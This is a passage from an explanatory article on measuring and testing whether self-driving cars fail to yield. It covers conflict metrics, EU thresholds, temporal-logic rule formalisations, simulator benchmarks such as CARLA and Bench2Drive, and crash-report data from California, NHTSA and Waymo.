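Required deceleration comes closest to the legal idea, because it measures what the priority driver had to do. If the car must cover a distance d, is travelling at speed v and must not arrive before time T, then:

a = 2 × (v × T − d) ÷ T²

From 42 metres, with T = 4.0 seconds, the driver must brake at 2 × (56 − 42) ÷ 16 = 1.75 m/s² just to avoid contact. To leave the same 1.0-second margin as in the 70-metre case, T is 5.0 seconds and the required braking is 2 × (70 − 42) ÷ 25 = 2.24 m/s². This formula works only if the car is still moving at time T. If the car would have to stop, the formula is v² ÷ 2d, which would give 2.33 m/s² from 42 metres. From 70 metres the driver need not brake at all.

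An engineer who counts only "hard braking" of 3 m/s² or more will therefore miss the violation. Neither case reaches the threshold.

All these figures assume that the priority driver starts braking the instant the other car moves, which no human does. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the priority car covers 21 of its 42 metres before it starts braking. It must then brake at about 4.5 m/s² to avoid contact, which is firm braking. The same manoeuvre therefore falls well below or well above the threshold, depending on whether the calculation includes a reaction time.

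| Measurement | Priority car 70 m away | Priority car 42 m away |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | none | none |
| PET | 1.0 s | 1.0 s, after braking |
| Lowest TTC | 3.0 s | 1.5 s |
| Braking needed to avoid contact, starting at once | none | 1.75 m/s² |
| Braking needed to avoid contact, after 1.5 s | none | 4.5 m/s² |
| Gap if the priority car keeps its speed | 1.0 s | −1.0 s |

The test in the last row is probably the clearest for an ordinary crossing. It takes the time when an undisturbed priority car would have reached the zone and subtracts the time when the self-driving car clears it. If the result is negative, the priority car had to change its speed or path.

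Researchers often use several measurements at once. *Real-World Evaluation of two Cooperative Intersection Management Approaches* (2024) scores manoeuvres with a two-dimensional TTC, PET and required deceleration, taking the worst value of each during the encounter. It defines required deceleration differently from the definition above, as how hard each vehicle would have to brake if all the others suddenly braked at 3.4 m/s². In the same study, the planner that moved traffic more efficiently also had more critical values for PET and required deceleration. Cars that coordinate their crossing can agree to pass close together, so a short PET between them is weak evidence that one failed to yield.

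### The numbers in European law

The EU has put some of these quantities into law. Its rules for approving fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, cover turning and crossing where there are no more specific traffic rules. Under these rules, priority traffic "should not have to decelerate". They also set a minimum for the priority vehicle's TTC to the point where the two paths meet, based on its speed, a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and a deceleration of at most 3 m/s². An amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), replaced the accompanying drawing but did not change these values.

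A driver who reacts for 1.5 seconds and then brakes at 3 m/s² needs a time-to-collision (TTC) of at least 1.5 + v ÷ 6 seconds to stop, which is 3.8 seconds at 14 metres per second. The 42-metre case, with 3.0 seconds, fails, while the 70-metre case, with 5.0 seconds, passes when the car sets off. But the regulation requires that the TTC "never" fall below this minimum, and by the time the car has cleared the zone, the priority vehicle is only 1.0 second away. If "never" covers the whole manoeuvre, the 70-metre case fails too, and the car needs a gap of 7.8 seconds, or 110 metres.

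Manufacturers may also replace the default parameters, including the 3 m/s² value, if they document their own and show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk.

### Turning a Highway Code rule into a formula

Measurements show how close two cars came, but a traffic rule also sets an order of events, such as stopping before going. Researchers express that order in temporal logic, which adds words about time, mainly "always", "eventually", "next" and "until", to the "and", "or", "not" and "if … then" of ordinary logic. *Ensuring Safety at Intelligent Intersections* (2024) gives the examples "always stay below 50 km/h" and "eventually turn left". A program can go through a recording moment by moment and report whether such a formula holds.

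Schwammberger and Alves (2021), in *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules*, set out formulas for three rules of the British Highway Code. Rule 171 covers stop signs: drivers must stop behind the line and wait for a safe gap before moving off. The translation starts by listing facts that are either true or false at each moment: there is a stop sign, the car has stopped, there is a safe gap, the car enters. "Wait for a safe gap" becomes "stopped until safe gap". The gap must also last until the car goes, which adds a second "until". The whole formula is:

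stop sign → always ( stopped until ( safe gap and ( safe gap until enter ) ) )

The formula has two faults. The first comes from the word "until". In temporal logic, "A until B" is true if B is already true, even if A never happens. A car that reaches an empty junction has a safe gap at once, so the formula allows it to roll over the line without stopping. The rule forbids this with a "MUST", so the formula wrongly permits Tesla's rolling stop.

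The second fault is in "always", which makes the formula apply at every moment, including after the car has crossed and driven away. The car is then no longer stopped and will not enter the junction again, so, read strictly, it violates the formula. The explanation in plain words makes clear that the formula is meant for a car waiting at the junction, but a program would apply it as written.

A pattern from Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, avoids the second fault. They split each rule into a premise, which describes when it applies, and a conclusion, which describes what the driver must then do. Exceptions go into the premise with a "not" in front of them. For a stop sign this gives:

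always ( the car crosses a stop line → it stood still there first, and there is a safe gap )

The arrow makes the rule apply only at the moment the car crosses, and "stood still there first" requires the car to have stopped before then, so a car that crosses without stopping now breaks the rule even if the road is empty.

"Safe gap" is still undefined. Schwammberger and Alves argue that a safe gap concerns space, which the usual temporal logic does not describe, so they add a logic in which a car can reserve a stretch of road or claim one it intends to use. However, their model has no pavements and treats a pedestrian who wants to cross as a fixed object that blocks the whole width of the road. This works for someone already on the crossing, but it doesn't help to decide whether a pedestrian looking at her phone near the kerb is about to step out.

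The same tools can express the opposite failure, which is hesitating too long. The rule "Always (the car is at the line and has a safe gap → it eventually enters)" requires that a car not hesitate for ever. With a time limit of, say, five seconds, a program could flag a car that sits at an empty junction.

### A program for German junctions

*Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) gives the fullest translation of junction rules into temporal logic among these works. It draws on the German traffic regulations, court decisions, legal commentaries and advice from lawyers, and uses a version of the logic with time limits, so that a rule can require something "within the next second".

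Their program decides who has priority by giving each approach a number based on its sign and the car's direction of travel. The number is 5 for a car going straight along an ordinary priority road, 3 for an approach with no sign, 2 for a yield sign and 1 for a stop sign. The car with the higher number goes first. If the numbers are equal, the car on the right goes first, except that a separate rule requires a left-turning car to yield to oncoming traffic.

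A car without priority may enter as long as it does not "endanger" the other car, which the program defines with three tests. The car must not make the other brake. It must be out of the conflict area at least 1.0 second before the other arrives. If the other goes first, the car must wait 0.5 seconds after the other leaves. The second and third tests are PET thresholds, and they require a longer gap when the car without priority goes first.

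The braking test distinguishes the two example cases. The program counts one car as making another brake if the second car is at most 15 metres behind the first, measured along the second car's path, and is slowing at 1 m/s² or more. In the 70-metre case, the priority car never slows and PET just meets the limit, so the program reports no violation. In the 42-metre case, the priority car brakes steadily at 2.24 m/s², and after about 2.4 seconds it is within 15 metres of the other car, behind it and still braking. The program reports a violation, which it would have missed with a threshold of 3 m/s².

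It can miss a violation, however. Suppose the priority driver reacts at once, brakes at 4 m/s² for 1.7 seconds and then rolls on at 7.3 metres per second. The driver still arrives after 5.0 seconds, but all the braking happens more than 15 metres away, before the other car has entered the conflict area. The program therefore reports no violation, although the driver braked almost twice as hard. A car travelling at 14 metres per second covers 15 metres in about one second, so an alert driver will often have finished braking before getting that close.

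The stop-sign rule requires a car to stand still for 3.0 seconds within 1 metre of the line. The German regulations require a stop but don't give a duration, so the researchers chose the 3 seconds, as they did the 15 metres.

The paper tested the rules on drone recordings of human drivers at two German junctions with priority signs. Almost all drivers respected priority and gave way to oncoming traffic when turning left. About 90% complied with the stop-line rule, but most of the vehicles never passed a stop sign and so could not break it. If one vehicle in four had passed the sign, a 10% violation rate overall would mean that 40% of those drivers broke the rule. Some violators rolled through slowly, and others stopped on or just past the line. The paper also reports a rate of about 18% for running red or yellow lights, but those were simulated vehicles behaving at random, and most of the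 violators had stopped a little too late.

The "almost all" result is encouraging because a definition of yielding that faulted half of ordinary drivers would be a poor one, but it doesn't show that the program catches the violations that do occur. To test that, somebody would have to mark the failures in the recordings by hand and compare them with the program's results, and the paper includes no such comparison. The researchers did build test scenes by hand, and in one the program correctly marked a car that failed to give way at a priority sign.

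The program also leaves out pedestrians, cyclists, buses and police signals, and assumes a clear view of the junction. It therefore cannot check the situations involved in Waymo's recalls over school buses and over hand signals, or in Uber's crash in Tempe.

### Monitors since 2022

Writing rules this way is slow and requires people who know both the law and the logic (Manas, 2023), so researchers have tried to automate the translation. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) lists TR2MTL, a system that uses a large language model to turn traffic rules into temporal logic. It also lists a 2024 *Nature Communications* paper on monitoring whether self-driving cars drive legally while on the road.

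Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, went further and left out the hand-written formulas. They split five Chinese legal documents into 310 provisions and trained a language model to match each provision to the traffic situations it covers. The model then works out what a driver must and must not do in each situation. Its answers scored 0.73 for duties and 0.77 for prohibitions, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how many words they share with answers written by people. The best of the other methods scored 0.36 and 0.39. Shared words are a loose test of a legal duty, though, since "yield to the vehicle on the left" and "yield to the vehicle on the right" differ by one word.

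The team then installed the monitor in real cars. Twenty automated driving systems from research institutions drove 15 scenarios on real roads with computer-generated traffic. More than half of the systems failed to yield properly to emergency vehicles, to oncoming traffic at junctions without lights or to pedestrians at marked crossings. Experts checked the monitor's findings and agreed with them. The organisers designed the scenarios to provoke violations, so the results don't show how often these systems fail in ordinary traffic. The experts' agreement covers only the violations the monitor detected, so it doesn't show how many the monitor missed.

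Jian and colleagues suggest that many systems treat other road users as solid objects to avoid and keep no record of who has priority. Such a system will pull out in front of an approaching car whenever it calculates that the car can brake in time.

### Where to put the threshold

Maierhofer's team chose 1.0 second, the EU chose 3 m/s² and 1.5 seconds, and Canadian judges chose "sudden or violent action". These choices require the priority car to be at very different distances from the car at the side street.

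| Rule for pulling out | Shortest acceptable distance |
|---|---|
| Other driver can avoid contact by braking at 3 m/s² at once | 32 m |
| Other driver can stop, reacting in 1.5 s and braking at 5 m/s² | 41 m |
| EU floor, applied when the car sets off | 54 m |
| Other driver need not brake to avoid contact | 56 m |
| Other driver need not brake and PET is at least 1.0 s | 70 m |
| EU floor, applied until the car has cleared the zone | 110 m |

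The second row is roughly the British Columbian test, under which the 42-metre case is only just lawful. The Vienna Convention's "abruptly" is no more precise. The same encounter requires braking at 1.75 m/s² without a reaction time, which is hardly abrupt, and at 4.5 m/s² with one, which probably is.

Software that must satisfy the strict threshold in the last row will spend a lot of time waiting at the line. If 600 cars an hour arrive at random, 68% of the gaps between them are longer than the 2.3 seconds that 32 metres represents, but only 27% are longer than the 7.8 seconds that 110 metres represents.

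A threshold can be chosen from data to best separate real violations from harmless encounters, but because violations are rare, even a fairly good test produces mostly false alarms. The 2021 review of danger scores describes how to choose one using sensitivity, the share of real violations that a test catches, and specificity, the share of harmless encounters that it leaves unmarked. Suppose 1,000 crossings include 20 violations, and a PET threshold marks 100 crossings, 15 of them correctly. Sensitivity is 75% and specificity 91%, yet 85 of the 100 alarms are false.

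Calculating either figure also requires a reliable list of which encounters were violations. Such a list exists for crashes, but people have to write the one for yielding, and they will disagree about the 42-metre case for the reasons just given. According to the same review, sensible limits also depend on who is being assessed, so a TTC that is normal for a human driver may be wrong for an automated one.

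*Toward Safety-First Human-Like Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Time-Varying Traffic Flow* (2025) measures the degree of violation instead of applying a single threshold. It draws a protected area around each vehicle, based on the vehicle's speed, its braking and the density of traffic, and measures how far others intrude on it. The area is calculated the same way for a car on the side road as for one on the main road, so the program still needs a rule about who had priority. And because the area changes with traffic density, the same manoeuvre can be scored differently in heavy and light traffic.

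### Waves, arrivals and rules that clash

A driver on the main road may slow down and wave another car out. California law lets the other driver accept the offer, but Maierhofer's program would report a violation. Its data don't include waves or nods, so the recording shows only a car with priority braking while a car without priority crosses in front, which looks the same as a failure to yield.

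A program could check whether the priority car began to slow before the other car pulled out. That suggests courtesy, but it might equally suggest a driver who was nervous because the other car was creeping forward. Headlight flashes are also ambiguous. According to another training example in *DriveFoundry*, a flash from an oncoming car may be a warning and should not count as permission to turn.

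"Who arrived first" is also hard to define. At an all-way stop in California, arrival could mean the moment the car's front reaches the line or the moment its wheels stop turning, and a car that rolls up slowly may be first by one definition and second by the other. If recordings are taken every tenth of a second, two arrivals 0.05 seconds apart may appear simultaneous, which would give priority to the car on the right.

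Maierhofer's formulas do not include arrival order. Cars facing equal signs have equal priority, so the car on the right always goes first. At a Californian all-way stop, the program would therefore flag drivers who had correctly taken their turn. *Traffic Scenario Logic* (2024) can record whether each car is before, at or past the point where two lanes cross. This shows which car used the junction first, but not which reached the stop line first.

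*Decision Making in Urban Traffic* (2025), which models encounters as a game between road users, gives more right of way to the car that is closer to the stop line. Distance is easy to measure, but the closer car does not always arrive first. A car 10 metres from the line at 2 metres per second needs 5 seconds to reach it, while a car 20 metres away at 8 metres per second needs only 2.5 seconds and could arrive first even if it braked a little.

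Traffic rules sometimes contradict each other. On a German motorway, traffic on the main carriageway has the right of way, but where a lane ends, drivers in the next lane must let merging drivers in one at a time. Esterle and colleagues found that the regulations don't make the second rule an exception to the first, so the two conflict. A merging driver may not force their way in if nobody lets them in, and when cars collide during such a merge, the drivers often share the blame. A program has to apply one of the rules, and a court may later prefer the other.

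Regulators' wording can also be vague. An early draft of the EU's rules required an automated driving system to be "cautious with right of way at intersections", according to *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021). The paper also criticizes the draft for leaving phrases such as "sufficient space" undefined. A program cannot check for caution, so the numbers in the adopted rules are an improvement, even with the doubt over "never".

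Sisask and colleagues wanted to reward simulated cars for yielding, but wrote in August 2026 that they "have yet to come up with a general algorithm" for deciding whether a vehicle had yielded at a stop line.

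## How often do driving systems fail to yield in simulation?

The benchmarks for the most widely used driving simulators record collisions, stop signs run and distance completed, but they don't report how often cars fail to yield. A car that pulls out in front of a van usually loses points only if the two collide.

### Points for stopping, none for yielding

CARLA is a free simulator in which researchers test driving software on virtual streets. The tests are closed-loop, meaning that the software's actions change what happens next. On CARLA's public leaderboard, the driving score for a route is the percentage of the route that the car completes, multiplied by an infraction penalty. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives the penalty as

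P = 1 ÷ (1 + the sum of the coefficients of all infractions)

| Event | Coefficient | Score if nothing else goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 1.00 | 50 |
| Collision with a vehicle | 0.70 | 59 |
| Failing to yield to an emergency vehicle | 0.40 | 71 |
| Running a red light | 0.40 | 71 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.25 | 80 |
| Making another driver brake, without contact | none | 100 |

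The only penalty for failing to yield concerns emergency vehicles, and CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* lacked even that one.

The stop-sign penalty measures whether a car stops, not whether it yields. In the earlier example, a car waits on a side street while a priority car approaches from 42 metres away at 14 metres per second. If the side-street car stops at its sign and then pulls out, it scores 100 even though the priority driver has to brake. A car that rolls slowly past the sign with nobody in sight scores 80, although it has not failed to yield.

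Software built for these benchmarks can have the same gap. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) trains a planner to rate several possible speeds. The stop-sign rating depends on how hard the car would have to brake to halt at the line. The collision rating covers up to the next two seconds and gives the top score to any speed that keeps the car at least a metre from everyone else. In the 42-metre example, the priority car is still 14 metres away after two seconds, so once the side-street car has stopped, pulling out would get the top score on both ratings.

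CARLA ends a route if the car does nothing for 180 seconds, and it deducts points for driving much more slowly than nearby traffic. But under an older formula, a car could score higher by stopping partway than by finishing. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, each collision with a vehicle multiplied the score by 0.60. A car that hit five vehicles, evenly spaced along the route, would finish with 7.8 points. If it stopped after 40% of the route and two collisions, it would get 14.4. CARLA changed the formula because teams were looking for the best moment to stop. Under the new one, the same car gets 22.2 points for finishing and 16.7 for stopping early.

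### Ten routes for giving way

Most researchers now report results on *Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in the CARLA simulator with 44 types of staged situation. Each type has five routes of about 150 metres, for 220 routes in total. A car passes a route if it arrives in time without an infraction. The benchmark also reports results for five abilities, including "Give Way".

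That ability covers only two of the 44 types. In one, an emergency vehicle needs to get past. In the other, an oncoming car breaks the rules by straying into the tested car's lane on a bend, and the tested car has to make room. Neither type tests the order of priority at a junction without lights. Turns at such junctions count towards "Traffic Sign" and "Merging", which also includes motorway exits and cars leaving parking spaces.

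*DRIFT* (Aghajanzadeh, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes a BMW and Technical University of Munich system that has the best overall score among the 2026 results here, 97.03, and passed 89% of routes. The rule-based expert driver whose demonstrations trained many of these systems scores about the same, 97.02. Give-way scores, which come from *DriveMind* (2026), *Scene-Adaptive VLA* (2026) and the speed-scoring paper, are much lower. All eight systems in the table are neural networks that learn to drive from sensor data.

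| System | Driving score, all routes | Give-way routes passed |
|---|---|---|
| TFv6 | 94.7 | 40% |
| TFv6 with the speed-scoring planner | 92.3 | 50% |
| SimLingo | 85.1 | 53% |
| DriveMind | 81.4 | 70% |
| ORION | 77.7 | 30% |
| DriveMoE | 74.2 | 40% |
| UniAD | 45.8 | 10% |
| VAD | 42.4 | 20% |

Only 10 of the 220 routes test giving way, so a system can have a high driving score and a low give-way score. With so few routes, the give-way scores are also very noisy. DriveMind passed seven of the ten and TFv6 passed four. If the routes were a random sample of such situations, DriveMind's true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 89%, and TFv6's from about 17% to 69%.

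The merging score is steadier because it covers 80 routes, but it mixes different skills. TFv6 passed 58 of them. Only 15 of the 80 are turns at junctions without lights, and the total doesn't show how many of the 22 failures happened there. The DRIFT paper reports separate scores for 15 routes with left turns across traffic, where the system scored 84.5 without its language model and 96.9 when it consulted the model on every second frame. The team chose that frequency using the same benchmark, so they treat the overall gain as indicative only.

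More accurate perception would probably not fix most of the failures on this benchmark. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) tested five planners that received the exact position of every road user, and the best passed 36% of the 220 routes. When the researchers replaced that planner's exact data with a network's estimates from camera images, its driving score fell from 64.7 to 61.4.

*Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) tested a car on Bench2Drive that ignores its sensors and drives at a constant 5 metres per second towards the next point on its route, so it can't yield to anyone. On a ten-route subset that developers use for quick tests, it scored 48.6, while the well-known systems UniAD and VAD scored 53.4 and 52.4. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) notes that the benchmark's test towns also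 appear in its training data, so a good score is weak evidence of how a system drives at unfamiliar junctions.

### Simulators built from recordings

nuPlan, from the company Motional, and Waymax, from Waymo, start from recordings of real traffic. Their yielding situations are whatever the recording cars happened to meet, including unsignalised junctions and pedestrian crossings. Neither has a separate penalty for failing to yield. In nuPlan, a collision with another road user for which the tested car is at fault reduces the score to zero, and a short time to collision costs some of it. Waymax reports separate measurements, such as overlaps with other road users and driving off the road, without combining them into one penalty.

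Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues (2026) argue that simulators built from recordings often lack data on signs and road markings, so they can't check most traffic rules. Their benchmark, *TrafficSignBench*, has automatic checkers for 34 signs. Six of its 29 scenario types test priority at unsignalised junctions, roundabouts and crosswalks. At a yield sign, for example, the simulator holds back a line of cars on the main road and releases it as the tested car arrives, so the tested car always has traffic to yield to.

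Standard planners obeyed the sign and reached their destination in 2.9% to 9.0% of the tests. These figures are averages over all 29 sign types, including speed limits and banned turns. The planners had no explicit information about the rules, but one planner's score rose from 5.9% to 72.3% after it received signs as input and trained on rule-abiding drives. Low benchmark scores can therefore reflect missing information more than poor judgement at junctions.

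### A driving test for Autoware

Most benchmarks mix situations when the tested car must yield with situations when someone else must. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) makes it possible to separate the two. The team tested Autoware, an open-source automated driving system, in a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. Autoware received the exact positions of other road users, so the results reflect its decisions and not how well it detects them.

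Their first test, the Driver Licensing Test, has 14 scenarios. For each, the team used recordings of human driving to work out how hard the tested car would have to brake or accelerate to avoid a crash. It left out cases that needed almost no reaction and cases in which a crash was unavoidable, and sampled the difficult remainder most densely. Each case ran three times, and one crash in any run counted as a failure. Autoware passed 6 of the 14 scenarios. Eight of the 14 involve crossing or joining paths:

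| Situation | Who should yield | Cases | Cases with a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoware turns left across an oncoming car | Autoware | 53 | 0 |
| Autoware turns right as another car goes straight | Autoware | 37 | 11 |
| Autoware enters a roundabout | Autoware | 40 | 0 |
| Pedestrian on a crosswalk | Autoware | 50 | 0 |
| Oncoming car turns left across Autoware's path | the other car | 57 | 21 |
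| Another car turns right into Autoware's path | the other car | 72 | 39 |
| Another car enters the roundabout | the other car | 74 | 55 |
| Pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | usually the pedestrian | 33 | 26 |

When Autoware had to yield to a car, it crashed in 11 of 130 cases, or 8%. When the other car had to yield, Autoware crashed in 115 of 203 cases, or 57%. Autoware was much better at yielding than at avoiding cars that failed to yield to it. In one crash with a left-turning car, it started braking within a second but never exceeded 3 m/s², and it needed more than 4.3 m/s² to avoid the collision.

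The other cars in this test keep a constant speed whatever Autoware does. When Autoware must yield, this makes the test stricter than ordinary traffic, where an alert driver might brake to make up for its mistake. If Autoware passes by joining a roundabout ahead of another car without a collision, it didn't need that car to brake, but the gap may still have been uncomfortably small.

The same team tested a Tesla with Full Self-Driving (version 12.5.5) on the real track in ten cases at about 20 mph, five with a dummy car turning left across its path and five with a dummy child crossing outside a crosswalk. The Tesla passed all ten. If its true failure rate were 26%, it would still pass all ten about 5% of the time.

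### From scenarios to miles

In the second test, the Driving Intelligence Test, Autoware drives a continuous lap with six signalised intersections, three roundabouts and many other cars. At any moment, each simulated driver has a small chance of overlooking other vehicles, lights or signs for a while. The team adjusted those chances until simulated traffic crashed about as often as Michigan's drivers do, with 2.93 crashes per million miles in simulation and 3.00 in the state's records.

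At that rate, a tester would wait a long time for anything to happen. The team therefore made dangerous mistakes more common and corrected for this afterwards, a technique called importance sampling. For example, if a driver has a one-in-a-million chance of pulling out in front of Autoware at some moment, the simulator raises the chance 3,000-fold, to 0.3%, and counts any crash that follows as only 1/3,000 of a crash. The result estimates the crash rate when drivers err at their normal frequency.

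After about 3,500 laps, the estimate was 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The estimate includes crashes of every kind, such as rear-end collisions, and Liu and colleagues don't report how many involved a failure to yield by either side.

They do describe a crash that happened several times at roundabouts. Autoware is already circulating, so it has priority, and another car approaches the entrance without slowing. Autoware responds only once the other car is in its path, and the two collide. As with Uber's crash in Tempe, a count of the software's failures to yield would leave these crashes out, but a careful driver would have slowed on seeing that the other car wasn't going to stop.

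On some laps, Autoware also stopped when it should have kept going. While turning left on a green light, it slowed and stopped in the intersection for a car on the cross street, because its prediction software didn't account for the other car's red light. At a small roundabout, Autoware replanned its path around a car that had edged in, and then got stuck. The developers fixed that bug, but the crash rate excludes laps on which the car got stuck, so it could make software that gets stuck look safer than it is.

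### Looking for the hardest legal case

In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) tested four open-source autopilots: Apollo, Autoware, and the ones supplied with the simulators CARLA and LGSVL. They calculated the situations in which a decision is barely correct, rather than sampling traffic.

The team divides driving into open road, merges and crossings. Each critical case involves at most three vehicles: the tested car, a car arriving on the other road, and a car ahead on the far side of the junction. The team works out how quickly the tested car can accelerate and brake, then uses this to find the distances and speeds at which crossing becomes possible.

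In the side-street example, the car needs 4.0 seconds to clear the conflict zone, and the priority car travels 56 metres in that time. The car can just get across if the priority car is 57 metres away, but must wait if it is 55 metres away. Software that sets off at 55 metres has overestimated the car's acceleration. If the car on the far side is standing 3 metres beyond the zone, a 4.5-metre car has no room to clear the zone and should wait at the line however long the gap in traffic is.

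Every test case has at least one safe solution, so an impossible situation can't explain a failure. Passing the critical case also implies passing the easier ones, so fewer tests are needed. Random tests would seldom come close to the limit. If the priority car's distance varied evenly between 0 and 200 metres, only 1% of tests would fall within a metre of 56 metres, and tests that also came close to a limit for the car ahead would be rarer still.

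The method found accidents, software failures and breaches of traffic rules among the four autopilots. The accidents happened mainly because the autopilots overestimated what the car could do as it changed from approaching cautiously to crossing. The team also found excessive caution, which kept the car safe but left road space unused and could cause congestion. These 2024 results are for research software. They show that the defects exist, but do not show how often they would appear on a normal drive, because the team deliberately chose critical cases.

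The method also assumes that everyone else obeys the rules, so it can detect an autopilot that fails to yield, but not the weakness that caused Autoware's roundabout crashes.

A third way to find violations is to write the law as formulas and have a program search for drives that break them. *LawBreaker*, by Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022), did this for Apollo with Chinese traffic law. It used fuzzing, a method that generates many test inputs and repeatedly alters the promising ones. From a formula in temporal logic, the program can calculate how close a drive came to breaking a rule, then keep changing the traffic to bring it closer. *Testing Automated Driving Systems by Breaking Many Laws Efficiently* (2023) improved the search and broke more of the laws. Developers can use these searches to learn what can go wrong, but not how often it happens, because the program may make thousands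 of deliberate attempts to cause a violation.

### Drivers who always brake and drivers who never do

Whether a failure to yield lowers a planner's score depends heavily on how the simulated driver with priority reacts. Many simulators, including TrafficSignBench, use the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's speed from the distance to the vehicle ahead and their relative speed. If the tested car pulls out, it becomes the vehicle ahead, and the simulated driver brakes. This driver is never distracted and never refuses to give way, so a planner that habitually fails to yield may still finish its route with a high score.

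Replayed road users have the opposite problem, because they repeat what they did in the recording. NAVSIM, a benchmark that uses real driving data, simulates four seconds of the tested car's plan against them. In the 42-metre example, a replayed priority car arrives after 3.0 seconds and hits the car that pulled out, so the replay exposes a real violation. But if the tested car waits at a junction where the recorded car went, the vehicle behind may drive into it, because in the recording that space was empty by then. And a pedestrian who stopped to let the recorded car pass will stop again, even if the tested car would not have yielded to her.

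The same bad decision can produce a perfect score in one simulator and a crash in another. Simulating random human errors, as the Driving Intelligence Test does, is more realistic than either, but it still leaves out negotiation, such as a driver edging forward to see whether the other will give in.

### A rate per scenario is not a rate per mile

Autoware crashed in 30% of the licensing-test cases in which it turned right and had to yield to a car going straight. To turn this into a rate per mile, one also needs to know how often a car meets a case that hard:

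crashes per mile = turns per mile × share of turns that are this hard × chance of a crash in a hard case

If a car makes one such turn per mile and one turn in 1,000 is as hard as the test cases, it would crash about every 3,400 miles. If only one turn in 100,000 is that hard, the same test result implies a crash about every 340,000 miles. Both estimates leave out easy turns. If the software failed on just one easy turn in 10,000, those failures would outnumber the hard ones 33 to 1 under the second assumption, and a test made only of hard cases would never reveal them.

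The Driving Intelligence Test avoids this step because it models how often drivers make each mistake, so its rate per mile is only as accurate as that model. The team matched the simulated human drivers to Michigan's statewide crash rate, but the test lap has many junctions, where real people probably crash more often than average. The simulator also counts impacts below 5 mph, many of which people never report. Both would make Autoware look worse compared with humans than it is. But Autoware didn't have to detect other road users itself, so its crash rate could be higher in real traffic.

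## How often does it happen on public roads?

Nobody outside the companies can say how often self-driving cars fail to yield on public roads, because no public record contains both the number of failures and the number of times a car had to yield. The only available evidence is reports that companies, car owners, police officers and city staff file for other purposes, and these usually omit near misses.

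| Record | Who files it | What prompts it | What to divide it by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash report to the California DMV | the company | a collision | test miles, which companies also report |
| Federal crash report to NHTSA | the company | contact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury | miles, if the company publishes them |
| Disengagement report | the company | the car leaving automated mode during a test | test miles |
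| Complaint to NHTSA | usually the car's owner | anything that worries the owner | nothing |
| Police notice of noncompliance | a police officer | a traffic violation the officer observes | nothing |
| Parking ticket | the city | illegal parking | nothing |

### Crash reports and who had to yield

The Californian reports describe how each vehicle was moving, but not who had priority. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) analyses 168 crashes from 2014 to 2019 in which the car was driving itself when it crashed or until just before. The other road user was going straight in 55% of them and turning in 15%. The turning group could include both drivers who turned left in front of an oncoming self-driving car, who have usually failed to yield, and drivers who turned right from the lane ahead, who have not. A driver going straight may have just crossed a stop line and so may have had to yield.

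*Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (2025) sorts 322 Californian crash reports into 24 types of situation, a finer breakdown than in earlier work, but it does not settle how often self-driving cars violate right of way. Rear-end crashes were the most frequent, and the severe crashes happened at intersections. Other drivers were probably at fault in most of the rear-end crashes, but a self-driving car that pulls out of a side street into too small a gap may also be hit from behind. The paper could not trace how the self-driving software perceived each scene and reached its decision, because outsiders cannot inspect the software's inner workings.

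*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), published by Waymo itself, groups together 11 collisions in which another vehicle turned or crossed in front of a Waymo car that was going straight and had the right of way. Only one actually happened. The other ten are simulations of what would have happened if the person supervising the car had not taken over. In one of the 11, the other vehicle ran a stop sign, and in another it turned left across the Waymo car's path. The Waymo car was at or below the speed limit in all 11. Because the group includes only other people's failures to yield, it can't show how often Waymo's own cars failed to yield.

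Federal reports cover more of the country. Under NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, companies must report crashes of automated driving systems and certain crashes in which driver assistance was on. The threshold for automated systems is low. In 41% of the collisions that Waymo reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. The reports therefore consist largely of scrapes, which human drivers seldom report.

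For driver assistance, missing detail is the bigger problem. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe federal records with parts redacted. When a company redacts its description of a crash, an outsider can't work out who had priority. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, reports that a Tesla Model 3 with driver assistance engaged ran a stop sign in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and killed an 82-year-old man. Calculating a rate would require the number of stop signs that Teslas approach in this mode.

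### Waymo's crashes compared with human drivers'

Waymo publishes both its crashes and its miles, so its crash rate can be compared with that of human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver through January 2025. Waymo's cars were in 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have been over the same distance (95% confidence interval: 87% to 99%). Intersection crashes contributed more to the total reduction in crashes than any other crash type.

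Waymo's newest release, published on 24 September 2026, covers 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas up to the end of June. The company compares its crash count with an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had on those miles. The ranges in the last column reflect chance variation in Waymo's count, but not uncertainty in the human estimate.

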